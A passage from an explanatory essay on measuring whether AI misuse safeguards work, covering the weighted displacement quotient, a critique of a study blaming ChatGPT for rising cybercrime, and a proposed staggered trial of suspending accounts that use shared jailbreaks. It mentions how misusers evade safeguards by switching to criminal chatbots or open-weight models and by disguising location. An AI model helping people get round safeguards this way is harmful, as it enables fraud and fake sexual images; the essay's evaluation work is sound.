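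The buyer's estimate of that chance depends on trust in the seller, which is scarce in this market. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* quotes Chester Wisniewski of Sophos as saying that scammers often scam other would-be scammers. Buyers who expected an independent model have instead received resold access to Grok. Sellers can also become more cautious. WormGPT, an early chatbot for writing malicious software, began to restrict what customers could do with it, and its maker told Krebs on Security (2023) that it was turning into "a more controlled environment". Buyers can avoid sellers by running an open-weight model at home, but the most capable ones need far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

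For now, switching has drawbacks for most people, and bigger ones for beginners than for experts. These drawbacks will probably shrink as open-weight models improve, so a measure that produced a net reduction in 2024 might produce a smaller one today.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, devised a way to compare what a measure gains in one place with what it loses nearby. It needs counts from before and after the measure for three places. For AI, A could be the model with the new safeguard, B a likely substitute, and C a comparison that neither the safeguard nor its displaced users affect. The weighted displacement quotient is

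(change in B/C) ÷ (change in A/C)

Dividing by C adjusts for anything that raises or lowers misuse everywhere, such as a school holiday. Suppose monthly cases of misuse on A fall from 1,000 to 600, those on B rise from 500 to 600, and those on C stay at 2,000. B/C rises from 0.25 to 0.30, a change of 0.05. A/C falls from 0.50 to 0.30, a change of −0.20. The quotient is 0.05 ÷ −0.20 = −0.25, so displacement has cancelled a quarter of the gain. The safeguard prevented 400 cases on A, 100 reappeared on B, and the net reduction is 300.

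If A has improved relative to C, a positive quotient means that B improved too, which suggests diffusion. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain, and one below −1 means that the measure made things worse overall. If A hasn't improved, there is no gain to displace, so the quotient means little.

The result depends heavily on C. In the next table, A and B change exactly as before, and only the comparison differs.

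| C before | C after | Quotient | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | −1 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | −0.25 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 2,400 | 0 | 600 |

If misuse was falling by a fifth everywhere, A would have dropped to 800 cases and B to 400 without the safeguard. In that case, the safeguard prevented 200 cases on A, and all 200 reappeared on B. If misuse was rising by a fifth everywhere, B's increase matched the trend, and no misuse moved there from A.

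Guerette gives the example of a poor neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, where police and residents tried patrols, better lighting and youth work. The number of crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while it rose from 308 to 318 in a comparison area. The quotient is 0.26, a sign of diffusion. (The guide prints 0.411, which doesn't match these counts.) In total, the project prevented about 131 crimes.

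A good comparison (C) is harder to find for AI than for a neighbourhood, because people can move to almost any other model. Suppose 200 of the 400 cases that leave A reappear elsewhere, 100 on B and 100 on C. C rises to 2,100, and the quotient becomes −0.17. Displacement then appears to have cancelled a sixth of the safeguard's gain, when it actually cancelled half. A provider might get a better estimate by choosing a comparison that displaced users are unlikely to join, such as a service in a language few of them speak.

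Choosing B is difficult too. If B is a huge service with 100,000 cases a month, an extra 100 will be indistinguishable from normal variation. If B is an open-weight model, nobody can count how often people misuse it on their own computers, and leaving it out makes the quotient look better than it should. The quotient treats every case alike, so it can't show whether the displacement was benign or malign.

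### A study that blamed ChatGPT

Evaluating a safeguard by plotting misuse over time and looking for a change on the day it started can go wrong. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used this approach, called interrupted time series analysis, to ask whether ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 had increased cybercrime. Their study illustrates the problems, although it examines a model's release rather than a safeguard.

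They used two public databases. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses involved in spam, hacking and similar activity, and supplied more than 464 million from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, and supplied 281,115 from January 2021 to October 2023. For each, they fitted this equation to the weekly counts:

reports = β₀ + β₁ × week + β₂ × (1 after the release, 0 before) + β₃ × weeks since the release

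Here β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is any jump at the release, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards.

Reported addresses jumped by 1.12 million a week (95 percent confidence interval 0.63 to 1.61 million), about 24 percent above the level the earlier trend implied. Scam reports jumped by 722 a week (416 to 1,028), or roughly 76 percent. Both jumps remained statistically significant when Luu and Samuel adjusted for correlation between successive weekly counts and, for the scams, for the price of Bitcoin. The upward trend in scam reports also steepened, but that change did not remain statistically significant after these adjustments.

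The jumps in the data are real, but without a comparison series, the design can't show that ChatGPT caused them. Anything else that changed around the same time could be responsible. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt 19 days before ChatGPT's release, leaving many worried customers for scammers to exploit, and controlling for Bitcoin's price wouldn't capture that. The address data contain only one December, which falls immediately after the release, so a seasonal rise would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

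The databases also count reports rather than crimes. If more companies connect their security software to AbuseIPDB, reports go up even if attacks don't. Luu and Samuel don't report repeating the analysis with other dates to see whether similar jumps appeared when nothing had happened.

The timing is also odd. Criminals needed time to hear about ChatGPT, learn to use it and build something with it, so a gradual rise would be more likely, but the address data show a sudden jump followed by a slight decline that could be due to chance. Dupont and colleagues still found mostly experimentation on cybercrime forums more than two years later. Luu and Samuel advise caution about causes, and their results are weak evidence that ChatGPT increased cybercrime.

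If a provider introduced a filter everywhere on one day and announced a fall in misuse a month later, its claim would have the same weaknesses. Collier and colleagues' study of police adverts was more convincing mainly because it had a comparison country.

### A better trial

Suppose a provider wants to know whether suspending accounts that use known shared jailbreaks reduces fraud and fake sexual images. It could divide its market into 24 countries or regions and stagger the rule's introduction, adding four places each month in random order over six months. Until the last step, some places have the rule and others don't, so the release of a new open-weight model would affect both groups. Everyone eventually gets the rule, which makes the delay easier to justify. It would still be wrong to delay a safeguard that the provider had good reason to think would prevent a mass killing or the abuse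 of a child.

Randomising by country can bias the results because jailbreak-sharing communities cross borders. Members in countries without the rule can keep testing and posting methods that members elsewhere copy, so the trial may underestimate how well the rule would work if it applied everywhere. Some users will also disguise their location to escape the rule, which shifts misuse into the comparison group and makes the rule look more effective than it is.

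The provider would also need counts from at least two other companies, one its users are likely to switch to and one they aren't. Competitors may be reluctant to share them, but an independent body could collect the counts and publish only totals. The companies would have to define misuse the same way and keep their own safeguards unchanged during the trial, or at least record every change. With these figures, the provider could calculate the quotient after each step.

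Before the trial starts, the provider should publish what it will count, for how long, and which result matters most. Otherwise it can choose the most favorable result afterwards. With ten unrelated outcomes and the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a "significant" change even if the rule has no effect.

Forum posts are the easiest thing to count but among the least informative, since a fall may only mean that members have moved to a private group. Counting successful uses of a method on the provider's own model is better, but this leaves out anyone who has switched to another model. The trial should therefore also count harm, using police reports of fraud, requests to remove fake images and surveys of victims in each country. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online can report it no matter which model made it, so these counts include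 harm by people who have switched to open-weight models, whose use no company can see.

Counting harm requires a lot of data, because misuse with shared jailbreaks may be a small part of the total. If a country has 10,000 fraud reports a month and 2 percent of them involve a shared jailbreak, a rule that prevented all the jailbreak cases would reduce the total by 200. A monthly count of 10,000 commonly varies by about 100 through chance alone, and real crime figures vary more than that. A trial would need many countries and many months to detect the effect of a rule that prevented only some of the jailbreak cases.

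The trial should also continue for some time after the last country gets the rule, since displacement can take a while to appear as people learn about alternatives. The provider should count the honest users whose accounts it suspends, because a rule that prevents 300 cases of misuse but locks out 30,000 innocent people may not be worth having. No provider appears to have published a trial like this.
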